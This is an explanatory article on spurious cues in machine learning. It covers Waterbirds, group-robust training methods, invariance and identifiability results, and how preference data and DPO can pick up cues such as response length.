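# Can human preference data teach a model to ignore spurious cues that its training data leaves in place?

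## What are spurious cues, and what are the two ways of training them away?

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but does not determine it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), describes neural networks that detected pneumonia from the metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals rather than from signs of the disease. The state of the lungs is a core feature (some papers write "causal feature"), meaning one that does determine the answer. A model that relies on the tokens will look accurate as long as the tokens predict the disease, but it will fail at a hospital where they do not.

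The same thing happens in chatbots, which developers train partly on people's choices between two answers. If people have mostly chosen the longer answer, a model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Hospital data is hard to use for studying spurious cues, because nobody knows exactly how strong the cue is or where it fails. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore built Waterbirds, a dataset in which they set the cue themselves. The task is to sort bird photographs into waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards) and landbirds (every other species). The researchers cut each bird out of its original photograph and pasted it onto a background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the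 waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious cue, because the species alone determines the label.

A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the cue, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The table gives the training group sizes from *ExMap* (2024) and the test group sizes from *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows the score of a rule that answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" whenever it is land.

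| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

The rule ignores the bird and still gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%. It gets half of the test images right, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Such a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

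Because an average can conceal a failure on a rare group, researchers usually report worst-group accuracy as well. For a classifier $f$ it is the lowest of the accuracies on the separate groups:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$$

The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Ideally, a model would be invariant to the cue, meaning that its judgement would stay the same when the cue changed but the core features did not. For example, a classifier's output should not change if the forest behind a gull is replaced with a lake. High worst-group accuracy is good evidence of invariance, but it does not guarantee it. The Waterbirds test set has 5,794 images, one for each test photograph in the source bird collection, so no bird appears on both backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy therefore compares different birds on different backgrounds, and a model could do well on all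 four groups even if its confidence still changed with the background.

### Why ordinary training relies on the background

The standard way to train a classifier is to minimise its average error on the training examples, a procedure known as empirical risk minimisation. With $n$ images $x_i$, their labels $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that grows as the model's prediction gets worse, training looks for the parameters

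$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This formula doesn't refer to the background or distinguish legitimate features from accidents of how the photographs were collected. Every image counts equally, so a model that misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land would lose only about 1.2 percentage points of training accuracy. Ye and colleagues explain that training on average error favours the cue when it is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn than the legitimate feature. Water in the background is presumably easier to learn than the shape of a bill.

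Sagawa and colleagues measured the result with a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, which scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so it describes performance on the same mix of images as in training. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem, because the fully trained network classified every training image correctly in all four groups, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It could fit those images one by one without learning anything that carried over to new waterbirds on land. After a single pass through the data, the network averaged 93.8% but scored only 6.7% on its worst group, close to what it would score by using the background alone.

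Those figures are from 2019. Image models have improved a great deal since, and the gap has narrowed but not closed. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) fine-tuned two models that had learned from images paired with text. CLIP reached 88.8% on average and 72.6% on the worst group, and the newer SigLIP 2 reached 86.9% and 70.3%. Yazdan Parast and colleagues report 90.2% and 74.6% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. The averages are not strictly comparable between papers, because the test mixes differ, but the worst-group figures are similar. A better image encoder is evidently not enough to make a model rely on the feature the label is about. When Zaazou and Thomas removed all the exceptions from the training data, so that every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, worst-group accuracy fell to 23.8% for CLIP and 19.4% for SigLIP 2.

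### Learning from comparisons

Unlike a bird photograph, an answer to "How should I prepare for a job interview?" has no correct label. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one or grade an answer on an absolute scale, so developers of language models collect preference data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a model produces two responses to a prompt $x$ and a person chooses between them. The chosen response is written $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "loser"). A comparison with a winner is called a strict pair. Some studies also let people declare a tie when they judge the two responses equally good.

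Turning such choices into something a model can learn from takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has an underlying score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores:

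$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

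Nobody observes the scores, so developers estimate them. A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a small extra layer, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all comparisons in the dataset. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of zero costs about 0.69, a margin of two in the right direction about 0.13, and a margin of two in the wrong direction about 2.13. Training thus pushes winners above losers, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the reward model has the wrong way round.

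In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the same model as it stood before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. They began from a known result about the penalised problem, whose best possible solution is

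$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each response and raises or lowers it according to the score. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

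The troublesome part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is very expensive even to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

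The language model $\pi_\theta$ now also serves as the reward model. Its implicit score for a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability when training began. Each update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with more weight on pairs where the loser has the higher implicit score.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, consider a simplified model that scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. DPO then amounts to logistic regression (the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) on the differences between the winner's features and the loser's. Features with the same value in both responses cancel out, but any feature that differs can receive weight, even if it wasn't the reason for the person's choice,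 because the data record only the choice. The same problem arises when the bird classifier learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

### Length as a spurious cue

Length is the most familiar example in language. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to users' questions at greater length while trying to keep everything else the same. In one example, the short answer names three health benefits of exercise (a healthier heart, stronger muscles, less stress) in ten words, and the long one makes much the same points in 41. The models they tested, some reward models and some chatbots acting as judges, ranked the longer versions higher 60.1% of the time.

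An even split would suggest indifference to length, so this is only a lean. The padding also adds some content, since the long answer mentions jogging, cycling and half an hour a day. Changing only the length of a text is harder than changing only the background of a photograph. The direction of the bias can vary too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found length-related bias in all five reward models they tested, but several of the newer ones gave long answers lower scores.

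Length also differs from a pasted background in that it sometimes matters. Someone who asks for a detailed itinerary, for example, is right to prefer the longer one. The useful invariance is therefore conditional, and Fein and colleagues require only that length make no difference to the reward when the correctness of the answer is held fixed. Moya and colleagues state the general version as an assumption that human preferences stay the same when spurious features change but causal ones do not. This assumption holds by construction in Waterbirds, but with text someone has to judge which differences should count, and the training data has to convey that judgement to the model.

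### The two remedies

Group-robust training uses labels that mark the cue to reweight or resample the data, or to refit the model, so that the model does well on every group, including the waterbirds on land. Preference training conveys the same information through human comparisons. For example, these can be counterexample pairs, in which the better response has less of the cue, or ties between responses that differ only in the cue.

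The second remedy is attractive because developers already use comparisons to train language models. Whether it works depends first on whether comparisons can specify the invariance at all, since a choice between two responses doesn't include a reason. If they can, the number needed also matters, because a fix that takes a handful of pairs is much more practical than one that takes a new dataset for every cue. Developers also have to notice a cue, such as length or a background, before they can collect comparisons about it, so the fixes may not work on cues that nobody has identified.

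## Why can the training data fail to show which cue to ignore?

In Waterbirds, the background is a spurious cue because the dataset's creators chose to label each image by its type of bird. A model in training gets only the images and labels, so the most it can learn is their joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of features and label occurs. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example to show that one joint distribution can fit two opposite accounts of which feature to ignore.

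### One dataset, two causal stories

The example has a label and two features, each of which is either 0 or 1. The label takes each value half of the time. Feature 1 matches it 75% of the time and feature 2 matches it 85% of the time, and the two features err independently of each other. That gives four possible outcomes:

| | Feature 2 matches the label | Feature 2 does not match |
|---|---|---|
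| Feature 1 matches the label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Feature 1 does not match | 21.25% | 3.75% |

The data come in equal parts from two environments, but nothing in the dataset records which example came from which. (An environment is a setting in which someone collected part of the data, such as one hospital among several.)

Suppose feature 1 is the core feature. A fair coin toss sets it, and the label is then set to match it with probability 0.75. Feature 2 is generated from the label and matches it with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, or 0.85 on average. The reliability of feature 2 therefore depends on where the data came from.

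Now suppose that feature 2 is the core feature. The coin toss sets it, and the label copies it with probability 0.85 in both environments. Feature 1 is the by-product, and it copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, or 0.75 on average.

Both stories produce the percentages in the table. The top right cell, for example, comes to 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 either way. A model that maximises accuracy on this data will follow feature 2 and get 85% of the labels right. That policy will keep working elsewhere if feature 2 is the core feature, but if it is the cue, it might match the label only 10% of the time in a new environment, and the model's accuracy would fall to 10%. More data of the same kind won't help, because it would only make the estimates of the four percentages more precise.

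Lin and colleagues prove that the problem is general. In words, their Theorem 1 states that for any joint distribution of inputs and labels that arises from core features and cues, another causal story generates the same distribution, and in that story at least one of the original cues is a core feature. The proof swaps the roles. With $x_v$ for the core feature, $x_s$ for the cue and $y$ for the label, the rules of probability always allow the factorisation

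$$P(x_v, x_s, y) = P(x_s)\,P(y \mid x_s)\,P(x_v \mid y, x_s)$$

The right-hand side, read from left to right, describes a process that generates the data by drawing the cue, then the label given the cue, then the old core feature given both. In this process, the cue causes the label. People reject this process for Waterbirds because they know that a lake does not turn a landbird into a waterbird, but they did not learn this from the frequencies in the dataset.

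### The paired digit tests

To test how this affects actual methods, Lin and colleagues used images of handwritten digits in red or green. In Colored MNIST, a standard benchmark, the label depends on the digit's shape, and colour is the spurious cue. They built a counterpart, MCOLOR, with these roles swapped. In both test sets, the cue matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
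|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the core feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The top row is an upper bound, because the researchers removed the cue themselves in that case. Every method that had to find the core feature without environment labels fell far below chance on one of the two datasets. Invariant risk minimization, which uses environment labels to look for features whose link to the label is the same in every environment, did well on both.

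EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) is the most instructive failure. It fits an ordinary model, uses that model to sort the examples into artificial environments, and then trains for invariance across them. This works on Colored MNIST, the standard benchmark, where the ordinary model relies on colour and colour is the spurious cue. On MCOLOR the ordinary model also relies on colour, but there colour is the core feature, so EIIL ends up relying on shape. Someone who tested EIIL only on Colored MNIST could have wrongly concluded that it discovers core features from inputs and labels alone. These networks were small, but a larger one trained on the same images would face the same ambiguity unless it had knowledge from another source.

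### What breaks the deadlock

Environment labels help because they split the table of percentages in two, one for each environment. The feature to keep is the one that matches the label equally often in both. If feature 1 is core, it matches 75% of the time in both environments, while feature 2 matches 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. If feature 2 is core, it matches 85% of the time in both, while feature 1 matches 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

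Training data can show which cue to ignore only if the cue relates to the label differently in different environments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove for a linear model that if the cues relate to the label identically everywhere, no amount of data will identify the core features. In their synthetic tests, which mixed four core features with 16 others, a method given nearly identical environments found 20% of the core features, about what random selection would find. With more varied environments, it found all of them. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also requires environments to differ for the core features to be identified, and adds the condition that cues must not compensate exactly for a missing core feature.

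Stability is also an imperfect test of whether a feature matters. In *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023) consider features that determine the label, but differently in different places, such as a phrase whose connotations vary between communities. Invariant risk minimization discards these features along with the spurious ones.

Group labels mark the spurious cue more directly. The background of a Waterbirds image is already visible, so a label recording it adds only the information that the background, rather than some other visible feature, is the cue to ignore.

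Other recorded facts about each example can substitute for environment labels. Lin and colleagues call these auxiliary variables, and their examples include the time or place of collection and human annotations. Write $Z$ for the auxiliary variable, $\rho(Z)$ for a way of using it to sort examples into environments, and $H(Y \mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. Their method needs two conditions:

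$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \geq C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho$$

The first condition requires that $Z$ add no information about the label once the core features $X_v$ are known. The second requires that, for each cue $X_s$, some way of sorting the examples by $Z$ reveal that the cue is unstable. Sorting freely by inputs and labels breaks the first condition. For example, putting every image whose shape matches its label into one environment and the rest into another would make even shape, a core feature, look unstable. EIIL has this weakness because it can assign each example separately.

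Human annotations can meet the conditions without including the cue. In one test, models learned to recognise smiling in photographs of celebrities from training data that linked smiling to gender. Accuracy on the worst part of the test data was 47.6% with ordinary training. The method of Lin and colleagues reached 67.3% with annotations of seven other attributes, such as youth, blond hair and eyeglasses, but it did not improve on ordinary training with only one of them. Invariant risk minimization, which received annotations of gender itself, did better, at 75.0%.

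Without any such information, an assumption built into the algorithm determines which cue to ignore. EIIL assumes that an ordinary model will rely on the spurious cue, and its success depends on whether that is true.

### How often the cue and the core feature come apart

Shape and colour predict different labels in about a third of the digit images, but these disagreements do not show which feature to trust, because neither predicts the label perfectly. When shape is the core feature, colour is the better predictor. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of conflict a structural failure, meaning that the most accurate model for the training data has to use the spurious cue.

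They distinguish structural conflict from underspecification, in which a training procedure could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. Waterbirds has no structural conflict because the species determines the label, so predicting from the bird is the most accurate policy whichever causal explanation is true. Whether a model learns to do this depends partly on how often the training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

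Sometimes the cues agree on every training example, so the data can't show which one to ignore. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that looks at the animal and one that looks at the ground both classify every training image correctly, and the label of a single cow in the desert would decide between them. Group-robust training can't help here because the groups it would emphasise, cows on sand and camels on grass, have no examples.

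When the training data leave several solutions open, accidents of training can decide what a model relies on. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds (the numbers that set things like starting weights) and had them rate how similar two sentences were. The versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between their tendency to associate professions with a gender and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. BERT is an old model, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) also concludes that minimising error is not enough in such cases, and that developers have to supply information specific to the task.

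Lee and colleagues propose a two-step method, DivDis, for finding which cue to ignore. First, it trains a network with two outputs that must both fit the labelled data, while pushing their predictions to be statistically independent on unlabelled images from the setting where the model will be used. One output can then learn to follow the animal and the other the ground. Second, a person labels a few of the images on which the outputs disagree most, and the method keeps the more accurate output. On a version of Waterbirds with every exception removed, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, against 34.8% for a pair of ordinarily trained models. With four labels from the new setting, it outperformed two other methods that had 128.

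Besides those four labels, the unlabelled images also provided new information, because they included birds on the unusual background. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that methods of this type depend heavily on the mix of examples in the unlabelled data. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when that mix moved away from the one that suited the method. Using the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. A few labels can be enough to choose between two candidate models, but only if one of them already follows the core feature.

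In the original Waterbirds data, only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on a land background or a landbird on a water background. These images make the bird a better predictor of the label than the background is, but a network can still get every training image right by following the background and memorising the exceptions, as the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained apparently did.

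### When the optimiser learns the cue first

A model can also rely on a cue even when the data contain plenty of exceptions, because the cue is easier to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses this mathematically for a small network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting the weights slightly after each batch of examples.

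Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to learn to combine them. The third number is the cue, which equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The XOR rule is always right, so every example where the cue is wrong is evidence against relying on it.

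Early in training, the network's weight on the cue grows exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule also grow, but the initial push they receive is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, so the cue gets a large head start. The network soon classifies most examples correctly and with confidence, and confidently correct examples hardly change the weights. Little pressure then remains to learn the XOR rule. The cue's own growth slows as well. At each step it is roughly proportional to

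$$1 - \lambda - \sigma(\bar\gamma)$$

where $\bar\gamma$ measures how strongly the network relies on the cue and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Growth stops when $\sigma(\bar\gamma) = 1 - \lambda$, which is when the network's confidence in the cue equals the cue's actual reliability. With 10% exceptions, that is a confidence of 90%.

The main theorem covers an extreme case in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows. After roughly as many training steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the cue, its accuracy approaches 100% where the cue is right and 0% where the cue is wrong. For a constant share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove only the early phase, in which the network learns the cue faster than the XOR rule. In their simulations of what happens next, several neurons picked up the XOR rule around step 500 when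 there were enough exceptions, while others kept the cue.

A simplified calculation for a single neuron indicates how the delay depends on the exceptions. Once the cue has levelled off, the core feature grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

which is about 0.40 for 10% exceptions and 0.09 for 1%. Learning is therefore more than four times slower with the rarer exceptions, and a developer who stops training early may get a model that follows the cue even though the data contained the evidence against it. The Waterbirds network likewise did far better on its worst group at the end of training than after one pass through the data.

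Longer training or a better optimiser may not always be enough to find the core feature. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search could find it from a moderate amount of data, but no efficient algorithm could, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. These are worst cases. The paper also describes several kinds of structure that make the search easy, and places Waterbirds among the easier problems.

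### What a human label has to add

If a person labels another thousand digit images from the same source, the new labels will follow the same four percentages and won't settle whether the model should use colour or shape. A human label can resolve this ambiguity only if it adds information that the joint distribution lacks. Labelling a cow in the desert adds such information because the training data contained no cows in deserts. Recording which hospital took an X-ray also adds information, because the image and diagnosis alone may not reveal the hospital. Where exceptions are present but rare, or the optimiser is slow to use them, the data already contains the evidence, and labels that mark the exceptions can help by showing which examples should get more weight.

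Preference data also has to separate the spurious cue from quality. If the better answer is nearly always the longer one, another thousand comparisons from the same collection won't make length and quality easier to separate. Pairs in which the shorter answer is better would help separate them, and pairs rated as ties might too.

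## How do group-robust methods stop a model relying on a cue?

In Waterbirds, the 240 images in which the bird does not match the background carry only 5% of the weight in the average loss. Group-robust methods give such exceptions more influence over training. They differ in how they do this and in what a person must supply, which ranges from a background label for every training image to a small labelled set for checking the result.

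Most of the evidence comes from Waterbirds and from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images that Sagawa and colleagues used show blond men. A network that associates blond hair with women therefore makes few mistakes in training but fails on blond men.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

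Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest one. With $n_g$ for the number of training examples in group $g$, the objective is

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

A person has to label every training example with its group $g_i$. The model never receives the group as an input, so nobody has to label images once the model is in use. The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the worst group's loss. A model that keeps the worst group's loss low should therefore perform well however common each group becomes.

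Jumping to the worst group at every step made training unstable in some of the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. Their algorithm instead keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights add up to one. At each step it picks a group at random, draws an example from that group and computes the loss. It then makes two updates:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell(\theta; x, y)} \quad \text{(then rescale all the weights to add up to one)}$$

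$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. If $\eta_q$ is 0.1, a loss of 2 multiplies the group's weight by about 1.22, while a loss of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.01. So groups on which the model does badly gain weight, and their examples change the parameters more. The procedure takes about as long as ordinary training.

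The new objective is not enough for a large network, which can fit every training image. Once the training loss is close to zero in every group, the worst group's loss can hardly fall further. With standard settings, group DRO scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group, the same as ordinary training. On Waterbirds' worst group, it scored 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training.

Sagawa and colleagues got much better results by preventing the network from fitting the training data perfectly. On Waterbirds, they strengthened the $\ell_2$ penalty, which discourages large parameters by adding $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, by raising $\lambda$ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0. The network then had to get some training examples wrong, and the objective determined which ones. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst group was only 35.7% on the training set and 21.3% on the test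 set. With group DRO, it was 97.5% and 84.6%. Stopping training early instead worked about as well, at 86.0%.

Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and testing: 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group in Waterbirds, compared with 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, the researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. This gives small groups more weight in training. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

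### Giving every group equal weight

A simpler approach is to balance the groups once, before training starts. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by

$$w_g = \frac{n}{n_g}$$

where $n$ is the size of the whole training set. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land then counts about 86 times and each landbird on land about 1.4 times, so all four groups contribute equally to the total. Drawing examples from each group equally often has the same effect on average. Subsampling instead discards images until every group is as small as the smallest one, which leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. Both techniques need the same labels as group DRO.

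*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that such balancing matched the best methods of the time, trained faster and added no settings to tune. But equal weights do not always produce equal accuracy, because some groups are harder than others. On MultiNLI, a dataset in which models judge whether one sentence contradicts another and words such as "never" are the cue, Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy of 64.8% for reweighting, 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. They also constructed a two-example problem in which the best solution has a worst loss of 0.6, but any fixed weights lead to a solution with a worst loss of 1.0.

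Developers who have no group labels can still balance the classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds, because they know the class of every example, but the results depend heavily on how they do it. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models on CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a cue for toxicity. When they sampled the rarer class more often or gave it a larger weight, worst-group accuracy fell as training went on, until it was no better than without balancing. They suspect that the network trained on the few blond men so often that it memorised them. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) reports the same collapse on both datasets when the balancing was by group instead of by class.

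Discarding examples from the larger class avoids the repetition, but it can remove the exceptions to the cue. Waterbirds has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird, so evening out the classes would cut the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. Discarding helps on CelebA because the scarce group, blond men, is in the smaller class, so none of its examples are discarded. LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise that discards some of the larger class and then draws from the two classes equally often. With two landbirds left for every waterbird, it reached 81.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 79.9% for drawing the smaller class more often.

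The 81.1% came from ConvNeXt-V2 Base, a pretrained image network with 88 million parameters. Zhang gives 69.2% for the smallest version, which has 3.4 million. Larger models were more robust only with suitable balancing. Without it, increasing model size could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 10%.

### Looking for a relationship that holds in every environment

Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses environment labels rather than group labels, so nobody has to say what the cue is. The aim is to find features for which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. Testing this directly is difficult, so the practical version adds a penalty:

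$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\rVert^2 \right]$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $\Phi$ is the network's output, and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures how much the loss in that environment would change if the output were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero when the network's confidence suits the environment.

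The feature described earlier matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so a network that follows it should be 80% confident in the first and 90% confident in the second. No single level of confidence suits both, so the penalty can't be zero. A feature that matches 75% of the time in both environments doesn't create this conflict. The method used this difference to find the core feature in both of the digit datasets that Lin and colleagues tested.

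### Refitting only the last layer

Group DRO and balancing change how the whole network learns, which may be unnecessary according to Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on their own version of Waterbirds, and it scored 73.8% on its worst group. When they replaced the test images' backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds did little better, at 95.5%. The first network had evidently learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

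An image network typically consists of many layers that turn the picture into a list of features, followed by a last layer that adds up the features with different weights. The method of Kirichenko and colleagues, called deep feature reweighting, first trains the whole network in the ordinary way, without any group labels. It then freezes the feature layers, throws the last layer away and fits a new one on a small set with equal numbers from each group. With $z(x)$ for the frozen features, the second step is a logistic regression:

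$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(w^\top z(x_i)+b,\ y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The last term is an $\ell_1$ penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. In the balanced set the background no longer predicts the label, so giving it weight does little to improve the fit. Only this small set needs group labels. The researchers took its images from the validation set, which is separate from the training data. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA.

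Some earlier work had found that refitting helped even when its data was as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested that the two-stage procedure had some benefit of its own. To find where the gains come from, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for each stage, while holding the amount of data constant. Refitting gave clear gains only when its data was better balanced than the original training data, and it did harm when the balance was worse. The earlier gain on Waterbirds arose because the images for refitting came from a validation set in which the backgrounds were already better balanced. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the balance of the second dataset, which someone has to provide.

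The method also depends on the network having learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a handwritten digit in the top half as the cue and an object in the bottom half as the core feature. Even when the digit matched the label in every training image, the frozen features usually contained enough information to recover the core feature. The exception was telling cars from trucks, which is much harder than telling a 0 from a 1.

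Even when the network has learned the core feature, the new last layer may not separate it from the cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign cases and none of the malignant cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin. The researchers pasted patches onto malignant cases to create the missing group for refitting and testing.

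| Group of lesion images | Ordinary training | After refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Refitting greatly improved accuracy on the malignant cases but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch, which became the new worst group. Accuracy still differed by 13 to 18 points between images with and without a patch.

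To see why, Le and colleagues mapped which parts of an image activated individual neurons in the feature layer. Some neurons responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and refitting the last layer could keep the first kind and drop the second. But it also kept neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Refitting only changes how much weight each neuron gets, so it can't keep such a neuron's response to the lesion while removing its response to the patch. This evidence comes from a few example images in one dataset, and the researchers caution that activation maps may be inaccurate.

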